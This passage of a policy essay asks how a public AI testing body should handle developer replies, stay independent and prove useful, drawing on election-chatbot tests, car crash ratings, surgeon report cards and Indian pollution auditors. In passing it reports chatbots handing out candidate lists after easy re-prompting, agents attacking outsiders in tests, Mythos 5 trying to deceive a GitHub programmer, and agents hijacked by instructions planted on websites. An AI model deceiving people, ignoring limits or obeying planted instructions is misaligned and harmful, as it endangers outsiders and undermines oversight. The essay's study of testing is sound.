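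The developer should get advance notice but no veto. Common Sense Media asks a company for information before testing its product, and completes the assessment even if the company doesn't answer. It shows the company the findings before publication and considers factual corrections, but the company can't edit or approve the report. METR had weaker terms for its GPT-5 report, which OpenAI could veto.

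Advance notice also gives developers a chance to game the result. Wren's developer could use its two weeks to fix Wren's behaviour only in the conversations that went wrong, then announce that the report was out of date. Common Sense Media notes in its report if a company changes a product before publication. A testing body should go further and run the new version on fresh conversations, then publish both results with their dates. This should show whether Wren has really improved, in which case its developer deserves the credit, or has only learned the old questions.

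### The right of reply

A developer may know something about its product that the testers missed, so the public should be able to read its objections. A test of seven chatbots before the American elections of November 2026 shows why a developer's reply helps but isn't enough by itself.

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of AI answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned the test from the digital arm of the consulting firm Dewey Square Group. The test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine. The testers took their questions from Google's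 autocomplete suggestions, so the wording was close to what voters type.

The chatbots' results varied widely around the average. About one in three of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. A report that didn't name the chatbots would have hidden the most useful advice for a voter, which was to ask a different chatbot or, better, check an official website.

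The error rates come from the October sample, whose size the announcement doesn't give. A hurried reader might think they come from all 151,872 answers, a total the announcement also gives. If Claude's share of the October sample was 60 voting answers, its error rate could plausibly be between about 23% and 46%.

Anthropic objected to the test. Its spokesman, Michael Aciman, told the broadcaster NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the testers did part of the research through the API. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report, also includes the testers' reply that they had compared Claude's API and web responses internally and found them comparable.

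Anthropic's objection was reasonable. The public website gives Claude default instructions, which Anthropic had been updating to improve how Claude handled requests for voting advice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) also describes directing people to accurate voting information as one of the company's election safeguards. A voter using the website could therefore have seen better answers than the testers did. But Aciman said only that safeguards "may" have been inactive, and Anthropic was well placed to find out which ones were inactive and whether they would have corrected the wrong answers.

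The testers' answer would be stronger with numbers. "Comparable" could mean almost identical, or only that a small check found no clear difference. With 100 answers from each interface, a gap at least as large as that between error rates of 33% and 25% would appear by chance about one time in five, even if the interfaces were equally good. The testers promised their full methodology for a final report after Election Day, so readers could not check it before voting.

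I lean slightly towards the testers, because they at least checked the point. Both sides could have settled it by asking the API and the website the same questions on the same day and publishing the answers. A public testing body should do this before it publishes its findings whenever it tests a consumer product through an interface that most consumers never use.

Some of the companies' other replies were about a different test, in which NPR's reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first, but four gave lists of candidates after two or three prompts, often once the reporters had said they were in a hurry. OpenAI replied that the experiment deliberately tried to draw out a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That may well be true, and it bears on how often the problem occurs, but the lists still showed that the refusals were easy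 to get round.

Anthropic likewise said that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations during one week of late September. This doesn't address the finding about wrong deadlines. Election questions also rose from 0.51% of conversations in Anthropic's earlier sample to more than 5% on Election Day, according to the company's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests, such as elections for judges. A company's reply can go out of date as quickly as a test result, so it should be dated too.

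A public testing body could send the developer each finding, with enough transcripts to reproduce it, and set a deadline for a reply. It should print each reply beside the finding it concerns, with the body's own answer underneath. If an objection could change the result and a new test could settle it, the body should run that test. If the developer doesn't reply, as SpaceX didn't when NPR asked about its chatbot Grok, the body should say so and publish on time.

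## Did published test results make other products safer?

Cars offer the best evidence that publishing test results can make a product safer. Evidence that restaurant hygiene grades also improved safety was later discredited. Publishing death rates for heart surgery may even have harmed the sickest patients.

### Crash tests above the legal speed

In the late 1970s, American law required new cars to pass a crash test at 30 mph, but buyers could not easily find out how each model had done. Joan Claybrook ran the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes and enforces US car safety rules, at the time. In a speech that the Australian road safety programme NRSPP put online, she recalled that the president of General Motors admitted to her in 1978 that his company tested its cars for compliance at only 31 mph. She had assumed that carmakers left a margin of four or five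 mph.

Claybrook couldn't raise the speed of the legally required crash test, because NHTSA had only just issued an airbag rule after ten years of controversy. But she could crash cars at a higher speed and publish the results. NHTSA began testing at 35 mph, which involves 36% more energy than the required 30 mph because energy rises with the square of speed. The New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) had no budget at first, so Claybrook used money meant for enforcement. A car that met the standard at 35 mph needed no separate enforcement test, but if it failed, NHTSA crashed another at 30.

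Some manufacturers responded before buyers had seen any results. At a lunch in Paris in 1978, Claybrook warned Japanese carmakers that their small cars had done badly and that NHTSA would name the models. When NHTSA named them the following spring, the carmakers had statements ready about their improvements. This account comes from Claybrook, who founded the programme, but later test scores did improve.

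Jack Gillis, a young NHTSA official, ran focus groups and found that car buyers cared about safety but assumed that all cars were equally safe, according to *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They’re Useless*. Carmakers had believed that safety didn't sell. Gillis put the test results into a free booklet, *The Car Book*, and 450,000 people asked for a copy after Claybrook offered it on television. The Reagan administration then stopped publishing it, so Gillis resigned and published it himself.

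Three insurance associations, representing 80% of the American car insurance market, founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, it began by supporting other people's safety work and became an independent research organisation a decade later under William Haddon, who had been the first federal highway safety chief. More than 100 insurers now support it, and they collect 94% of US premiums for private car liability cover, a figure IIHS's *Membership* lists among the reasons to join. Insurers pay for crashes, so they usually gain when cars protect people better.

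In early tests, IIHS also crashed 1972 models that carmakers had advertised as safer than the previous ones, and found that they cost more to repair, according to Frazier (2023) in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*.

Europe's programme, Euro NCAP, published its first results on 4 February 1997, for seven small cars. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017) reports that the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of four. The industry replied that nobody could build a four-star car. Volvo built one five months later, according to The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017).

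Britain's motor trade association called the tests "trivial and misleading" because they ignored braking and handling. Crash tests don't measure how well a car avoids crashing, but buyers seem to have found the results useful. The Rover 100 came last in February, and its sales from January to May were 32% lower than a year earlier, according to The Independent's *The high road to disaster* (1997). That figure includes a month before the results came out and doesn't compare the Rover with other small cars, so the rating may explain only part of the fall.

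### Do cars with better ratings kill fewer people?

A car's death rate depends on its drivers as well as its design. Sports cars, for example, have many fatal crashes partly because young men drive them too fast. In a study for NHTSA, Kahane (1994) largely avoided this problem by looking only at head-on collisions between two cars, since both drivers were in the same crash however carefully each had been driving.

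Kahane found 396 fatal head-on collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and NHTSA had tested both models or near-identical ones. He calculated how many drivers of each group of cars should have died, given the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes. In 125 of the collisions, one car had put more than a chosen amount of force on the dummy's chest and the other had not. The formula predicted 68.2 deaths in the worse-scoring cars, but 80 drivers died. It predicted 77.6 deaths in the better-scoring cars, and 74 died. The better score therefore went with a reduction in risk of

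1 − (74/80) / (77.6/68.2) = 19%

When Kahane combined the scores for the head, chest and thighs, the reduction was 20% to 25%. He chose some of the cut-offs because they gave the largest difference, which slightly exaggerates the result, but every version his team tried showed a reduction.

Belted drivers' risk in head-on crashes also fell over time, from 119 in cars built in 1979–82 to 91 in those built in 1987–91, on a scale where 100 is average. Test scores improved over the same period. Kahane cautioned that his study couldn't show how much of this was due to NCAP.

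A later study of side crashes, Teoh and Lund's *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, found a larger difference. It covered only cars with standard side airbags, so the airbags alone couldn't explain the result. In reported left-side crashes, 92 of every 100,000 drivers died in cars that IIHS rated "good", compared with 347 of every 100,000 in cars it rated "poor". After the researchers adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, the risk of death was 70% lower in the good cars.

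Teoh and Lund also calculated deaths per registered vehicle. If cautious people had bought the good cars and crashed less often, the good cars would have looked much better on this measure than on deaths per crash. The two gaps were almost the same, 75% and 73% before adjustment, so careful buyers probably explain little of the difference in deaths. They might still explain some, because cautious drivers may crash at lower speeds or wear seat belts more often, and the researchers adjusted for neither. The study could also be biased because IIHS was evaluating its own test.

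These studies are good evidence that high-scoring cars protect people better, but weaker evidence that publishing the scores made cars safer. Only 17% of the vehicles IIHS tested for side crashes in 2003 earned a good rating, while all of those it tested in 2010 did. During those years, however, carmakers also promised to fit more side airbags and the government wrote new side-impact rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the ratings.

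### Designing to the test

The clearest evidence that carmakers respond to ratings comes from the "small overlap" test, which IIHS introduced in 2012. A quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 mph. This imitates a crash where the corner of a car hits a tree or a pole and the main crumple zone gives little protection. Thirteen manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

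IIHS later took seven small SUVs that were all good on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the ratings they would have received:

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
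| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

Only one of the seven was good on both sides. In the RAV4, the wreckage pushed 13 inches further into the passenger's side than it had into the driver's, and the door came open. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because the supports for the pedals and steering wheel also strengthen the driver's side. But when IIHS ran an older test, with a wider overlap, on both sides of the RAV4 and the CR-V, both cars did well. Carmakers had a reason to strengthen both sides for the older test, because countries that drive on the left run it on the other side of the car, but only IIHS ran the small overlap test.

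The stronger structure did protect drivers, so this wasn't cheating like Volkswagen's with its diesel cars. IIHS had even encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. But the rating would still have misled passengers who saw it. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017.

A test can also lose its value when nearly every product does well on it. The US Government Accountability Office reported that vehicles earned four or five stars in more than 95% of the 2004 front and side crash tests by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). By the 2020 model year, 73% of the vehicles tested had five stars, and only one, a van, had fewer than four. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* called the rating "a mere participation trophy".

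A harder side test found large differences between cars that NHTSA had rated highly, so their high marks did not show that the programme had made them all safe. According to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), IIHS had rated 27 vehicles poor in its side test, and NHTSA had given 21 of them four or five stars. IIHS used a barrier as tall as an SUV and counted head injuries, whereas NHTSA used one the size of a compact car and left head injuries out of its side rating.

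The two organisations differed in how quickly they replaced an easy test. IIHS introduced the small overlap test when almost every vehicle was doing well on the old one. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), drivers of vehicles with a good score on the new test are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles with a poor score. The figure for side crashes is 70%, but comparing the two understates the newer test's benefit, because the 12% covers all frontal crashes and the test imitates only some of them.

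NHTSA has to ask for public comments before it changes its ratings, and a new administration can drop the work of the last one. In 2015 NHTSA proposed a large update for 2018 that never took effect. It adopted a smaller one in December 2024, then postponed it the following year. In *21st Century NCAP Recommendations 2.0*, even the carmakers' lobby, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asks NHTSA to review its plans every three years. The lobby also wants manufacturers to report more of their own results, with occasional audits. This would help NHTSA cover more models but weaken the independence that made the ratings worth reading.

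### The restaurant grades that seemed to work

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display, after a television report used hidden cameras to show filthy kitchens. A restaurant with at least 90 points out of 100 got an A, one in the 80s a B and one in the 70s a C. Diners could understand the grade at a glance before they sat down, whereas a crash-test report takes longer to read.

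In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie published a study comparing hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They subtracted the change elsewhere from the change in Los Angeles to cancel out statewide effects. The restaurant hygiene grades appeared to have cut admissions by about 20%. Inspection scores had also risen, and restaurants' takings had come to depend more on hygiene. For years the study was a favourite example of how a simple public grade could protect people's health.

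In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors have to report, and the finding did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began. If Los Angeles normally had 100 admissions a month and the outbreak raised that to 125, admissions would fall by 20% when it ended, with or without grades. Ho's team also applied the method to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect.

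The grades may still have led restaurants to clean their kitchens, without changing the number of people ill enough to need a hospital. But the rise in inspection scores is weak evidence of cleaner kitchens, because an inspector who knows that a restaurant is one point short of an A may be tempted to give it the point.

AI incident counts could mislead people in the same way. In July 2026, agents attacked outsiders during tests at AISI and OpenAI. If a public testing body opened in 2027 and had a quieter July, its supporters might credit its reports for the drop when the number of incidents had only returned to normal. A fair comparison would need several years of records from before the body opened, and records from some developers or countries whose systems it didn't test.

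### Did surgeons turn away the sickest patients?

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass operations in 1990, and soon added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

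Surgeons can lower their patients' death rate by operating better or by choosing healthier patients. Suppose a surgeon has 90 patients with a 2% risk of death and 10 with a 20% risk. On average, 3.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon refuses the 10 sickest, the death rate falls to 2% without any improvement in skill. The states' adjustment for patient risk should remove this advantage, but it can use only what is in the records, and a surgeon may notice frailty that the records leave out.

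David Dranove and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a 2003 study of patients on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. They followed everyone who went into hospital with a heart attack, including those who never had surgery, so surgeons' choice of patients did not affect who was in the study. Compared with other states, New York and Pennsylvania shifted bypass operations towards healthier people. The report cards also helped to match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall care became more expensive and outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

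Defenders of the report cards can cite a 1998 study by Eric Peterson and colleagues. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among elderly New Yorkers and by 19% among elderly Americans as a whole. New Yorkers weren't going out of state for surgery in greater numbers, and elderly heart-attack patients had become more likely to get a bypass.

Neither the fall in deaths nor the growth in surgery settles the argument. The fall in deaths covers only the people surgeons agreed to operate on. Dranove's team also found more operations, but the extra ones went to healthier people. A better objection to their findings is that their data stopped in 1994, when the report cards were only a few years old and surgeons may not yet have trusted that the adjustment was fair to them.

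Doctors' accounts suggest that some surgeons did avoid very sick patients. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors published in 1996, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill. Surgeons who disliked the report cards had a reason to exaggerate, but 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, also said it had become harder to find a surgeon for these patients. I think the avoidance was probably real, but the overall harm to patients is less certain.

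### Would publication work for AI?

Published ratings are most useful when they reflect real harm. Researchers could check crash-test results against real deaths because NHTSA records every fatal crash on US public roads, along with an identification number that shows the vehicle's model. No comparable record exists for AI. It would need to include the version of the system involved in each incident and how much people used that version, because a popular product can have more incidents than an obscure one even if it is safer.

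A testing body could start with harms that are common enough to count. A rough AI equivalent of Kahane's head-on collisions is when a criminal plants a malicious instruction on a popular website and agents from several developers read it on the same day. Investigators could then compare how many of each developer's agents followed the instruction, after allowing for differences in the tools and permissions their owners had given them. If agents that resisted hijacking in tests also resisted it on the website, buyers would have good reason to trust the test.

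Checking tests against real harm won't work for the worst dangers. Finding out whether a biology test predicts AI-assisted pandemics would require many such pandemics. The body would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as laboratory checks and uplift studies, and say so in its reports. It should also be willing to drop a test that turns out not to track harm. In August 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping a side airbag test that had shown no link with real injuries and was hard to reproduce, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a summary of the official notice.

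AI systems also change much faster than cars. Teoh and Lund drew on ten years of deaths, whereas Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after about two months. But Teoh and Lund had only 357 driver deaths across 72 groups of vehicles, or about five per group on average, so they pooled vehicles with the same rating. AI researchers could likewise pool dozens of short-lived versions by test score to learn whether the test predicts harm, even with little data on each version.

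Buyers would still need to know which version a rating describes. Carmakers also change their products, though less often than AI developers do. The Nissan Kicks, a small SUV, got a poor rating in an IIHS test that emphasises back-seat passengers, then a good one after Nissan changed the rear seat belts. The good rating covers only vehicles built after June 2026 (IIHS, 2026). A car owner can look up the build date, but a chatbot's user may not know that the developer changed the model overnight.

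If publishing test results persuades AI developers to act, the public could benefit much sooner than it did with cars. The average American vehicle is more than twelve and a half years old, so a safer design takes a long time to reach most drivers. An AI developer that fixes a fault after a bad report can give the repaired version to all its customers within days.

AI products are harder to compare because they do such different jobs. Even NHTSA's frontal crash ratings can be compared only between cars of similar weight. A testing body would have to compare agents only with others that do the same work with similar tools and permissions, and rate chatbots for children separately from chatbots for programmers.

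A public testing body would also have to avoid creating the incentive Dranove's team found among surgeons. If the body ranked chatbots by how many of their users came to harm, a developer could improve its ranking by closing the accounts of unhappy teenagers. Tests with simulated users partly prevent this because the body chooses the users. It should score the chatbot on all of them, including those the chatbot refused to talk to, just as Dranove's team also followed heart-attack patients who did not have surgery.

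Even a valid and fair comparison changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. Euro NCAP's star ratings pushed carmakers to protect the people inside their cars. Buyers had a strong reason to act on those ratings, since a bad car might kill them or their children. Euro NCAP used the same kind of stars to rate how badly a car would injure a pedestrian, but an early European Commission assessment called the industry's response "very poor". Only one car had earned four stars for pedestrian protection, and fewer than 7% had earned three. The Commission expected improvement only when a law required it.

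The United States took even longer to publish pedestrian safety results, releasing its first in September 2026, nearly half a century after its first crash ratings for people inside cars. NHTSA announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* that 102 models from ten manufacturers had passed, but did not say how many models had failed or how many manufacturers had submitted no data.

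Ratings that measure only the buyer's safety can make other people less safe. Some experts told GAO that manufacturers had stiffened large vehicles to improve their crash scores, which may have made these vehicles more dangerous to smaller cars. In frontal collisions between a car and a light truck or van, almost four times as many people died in the car as in the other vehicle.

Many of the people an AI agent might harm are, like pedestrians hit by cars, not the ones who bought the product. The programmer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive on GitHub hadn't bought Mythos 5. A company choosing an agent may prefer one that ignores limits, if it finishes more work and other people bear the harm. Publishing how often each agent attacks outsiders would help those outsiders only if large customers, governments or developers cared about the results. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses AISI found in GPT-5, but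 AISI had reported them privately before release, so the fixes are not evidence that publishing test results makes products safer.

A testing body can make buyers care a little more about harm to outsiders by tying it to something they want. IIHS does this with its Top Safety Pick award, which carmakers like to advertise. To win the award in 2026, a vehicle needs at least an acceptable score for avoiding pedestrians, however well it protects the people inside. An AI testing body could offer a similar award for workplace agents and refuse it to any agent that attacks outsiders, even if the agent does its job very well.

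AI tests would need replacing much more often than NHTSA's. In August 2026, NHTSA proposed to start rating drowsy-driver detection systems from the 2036 model year. Models beat Zero Energy much sooner than AISI expected. An AI testing body that had to consult the public at length before each new test would usually be testing for the previous year's dangers. It could instead consult on the kinds of behaviour it will test and leave its staff free to change the tests.

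When IIHS crash-tested seven small SUVs, all seven rated good on the driver's side, which carmakers expected it to test, but only one rated good on the passenger's side. A public testing body for AI should also run tests that developers don't expect. If AI agents leave a planted password alone in a payroll task, the body could hide one in a hospital rota, without warning, and publish both results.

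## Who should run and pay for the body so that it stays independent?

A tester is least independent when the company it tests can choose it, pay it and replace it. The best evidence comes from Indian factories, where researchers took those powers away from the companies and measured how their auditors' reports changed.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to hire outside auditors. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the factory's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

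Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. This happened even though an auditor couldn't serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

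The researchers and the regulator changed the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

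Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The figures for airborne particles were especially bad, with auditors reporting that 7% of factories exceeded the limit when the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on the factories that hadn't hired them. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, and didn't just attract more honest ones.

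Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories put less into the water. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for some of the fall. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

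The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got all the changes. Changing auditors every few years clearly wasn't enough, since the ordinary system already required it. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began.

Six American companies promised in September to hire AI auditors by the end of the year. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

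A testing body could easily copy the random checks. If a second team repeats a random fifth of the results, a tester who softens ten results has about an 11% chance that none of them will be checked. Paying testers for accuracy is harder to copy. Two readings of the same chimney should roughly agree, but a second red team may honestly miss a jailbreak that the first one found. If the body paid testers to agree, it would punish the better team. The second team should rerun the first team's recorded attacks as well as look for its own.

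The central pool in Gujarat held money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether industry money would compromise independence. A compulsory levy would probably work much the same way, though, because a company that must pay regardless of what the report says can't use its payment to buy a more favourable one.

### Enron and the audit overseer

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it other services. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from the other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in December 2001, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies the following year.

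In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget. Public companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee, so none of them can cut off its money after a harsh inspection.

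Congress left companies to pay their own auditors. A company's board still hires the firm that checks its accounts, though a committee of outside directors now has to make the choice. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. American auditors therefore still depend on their clients, even though the body that oversees them is well protected.

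### Four ways to set up an AI testing body

| Design | Who pays | Who picks the leaders | Where the expertise comes from | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Ministers or the president | Civil servants, security agencies, specialists on public salaries | Politicians suppress findings or cut the budget |
| Industry-funded body under government oversight | Developers, through fees | A board that may include industry members | Specialists on salaries closer to industry's | It goes easy on the companies that fund it |
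| Donor-funded nonprofit | Foundations and rich individuals | Its own board | Specialists who accept less money for the cause | A developer withdraws access, or a donor has a stake in the result |
| Private auditors under a supervisor | Developers, as customers | Each firm's owners | Competing firms | Firms win business by being lenient |

### Can a government tester resist politicians?

A government institute doesn't need developers' money, and it can draw on secret intelligence about attackers. But politicians can silence it, as the Trump administration reportedly did when it told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models.

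Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that no new American agency could be independent. He writes that since the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House. A president who dislikes a finding could therefore fire the person responsible for it. In September, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

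Gadinis would rather copy the body that writes international accounting standards. It began in 1973 as a club run by the accounting profession. The SEC refused to recognise its rules until it changed, and in 2001 the profession gave up control. Board members became full-time, left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of financial regulators has been able to veto board appointments, but it has no other power over the board.

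His argument is persuasive for an agency that makes rules or blocks products. A body that only tests and publishes could belong to Congress instead, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) does. The president can't fire the head of GAO, who serves a 15-year term. Congress would need to pass a law to give such a body access to developers' models, and could still underfund it. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half.

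Britain has a similar model in the National Audit Office, which checks government spending. Its head serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only with the agreement of both Houses of Parliament. A parliamentary commission, not a minister, examines its budget. AISI has none of these protections, but Parliament could grant them by law.

Security agencies can also weaken a government tester's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Involving the intelligence services is the obvious response, but it could turn the body into a branch of them that publishes very little.

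### Hassabis's plan for industry to pay

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on Wall Street's Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a nonprofit that regulates brokers. The brokers fund it and the SEC supervises it (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*).

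In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants a board that includes independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Most of the money would probably come from industry, so that the body could afford world-class staff and enough computing power. The body would test for hacking, biological threats and deception, and replace outdated tests perhaps every quarter.

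At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, any frontier model, American or foreign, would have to pass them before it could be offered in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

OpenAI's Sam Altman called the plan "thoughtful", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a government version (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Officials then circulated a draft presidential order, but it had stalled by August (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). In late October, a task force led by former SEC chairman Jay Clayton was still working out the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

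Critics say FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Kahn cites a former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who said its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but didn't use it in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that advises on lawsuits between investors and brokers, used public records to identify at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label.

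Defenders can point out that FINRA's board must have more public members than industry ones, and that the SEC can overrule it. The Council on Foreign Relations' article accepts the first point but warns that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

An AI version of FINRA would have a harder job because it would have far fewer members. More than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA, and the law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. If five AI developers each paid a fifth of a voluntary body's budget, one unhappy developer could cut that budget by 20% by leaving. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting with volunteers, but wanted a precise timetable for making the scheme compulsory.

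Hassabis's plan also fails to require the new body to publish its test results, although he wants developers to publish details of their models. Developers would help design the first tests, which would make it easier for them to prepare. Hassabis does want the body to write its own secret tests eventually.

The Council on Foreign Relations' article proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the work of defining what counts as safe. This restriction would stop them from buying an easier standard, but someone would still have to pay the testers.

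Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that spent $100 billion would contribute $50 million, more than three times CAISI's budget this year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the testers and pay them. This is close to the Gujarat system, but contributions would be voluntary, so a large contributor could still threaten to leave.

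### Donors who own part of the company

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, which relies on donations, test models the companies used internally and read the models' reasoning. According to METR, the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence it disclosed, but did not control the rest of the report. Those terms were much better than OpenAI's right to approve the whole GPT-5 report.

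METR told supporters in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that this access had let it put a limit on the risk without caveats that earlier projects had needed. It also suggested that checking a company repeatedly was a more promising way to assess misaligned models than checking once at each release. But any of the four companies could refuse access next year, and donations wouldn't restore it.

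Donors can have conflicts of interest too. Jaan Tallinn, one of the best-known donors to AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. People who made money from AI are more likely than most to understand its dangers and pay for research on them, so a tester that refused all such money might struggle to replace it.

The Youth AI Safety Institute shows the problem, because Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help fund it. The foundation controls OpenAI and owned about a quarter of it after a restructuring in October 2025. Much of the foundation's wealth therefore depends on a company whose chatbot the institute needs to judge. By contrast, the insurers who fund American crash tests usually gain when a test makes cars safer.

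The institute's parent, Common Sense Media, has shown that it can criticise a partner. It began working with OpenAI on AI guidance for families in January 2024, and later rated ChatGPT 5 "high risk" for young people. In 2025, before the institute existed, it rated Anthropic's Claude "minimal risk". If the institute gave Claude the same rating today, parents would have reason to wonder whether its funding had influenced the rating, even if the rating was right.

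The institute could reduce this doubt by publishing how much each funder gives and on what terms. It could also ask for several years of funding in advance, so that a funder couldn't punish it quickly. When it tests a funder's product, it could give the test conversations to a university that takes no money from AI companies and let the university publish its own score.

### Competing auditors under a supervisor

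Brundage and colleagues want many private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit. They argue this would avoid relying entirely on governments to have enough expertise and move fast enough. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), would set standards and could stop a bad auditor from working. The government would have final approval of the standards.

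Competition should attract people and money to the field, but it could also reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid them for ratings. Brundage and colleagues propose to counter this with standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and with compulsory disclosure of financial ties. They also want urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

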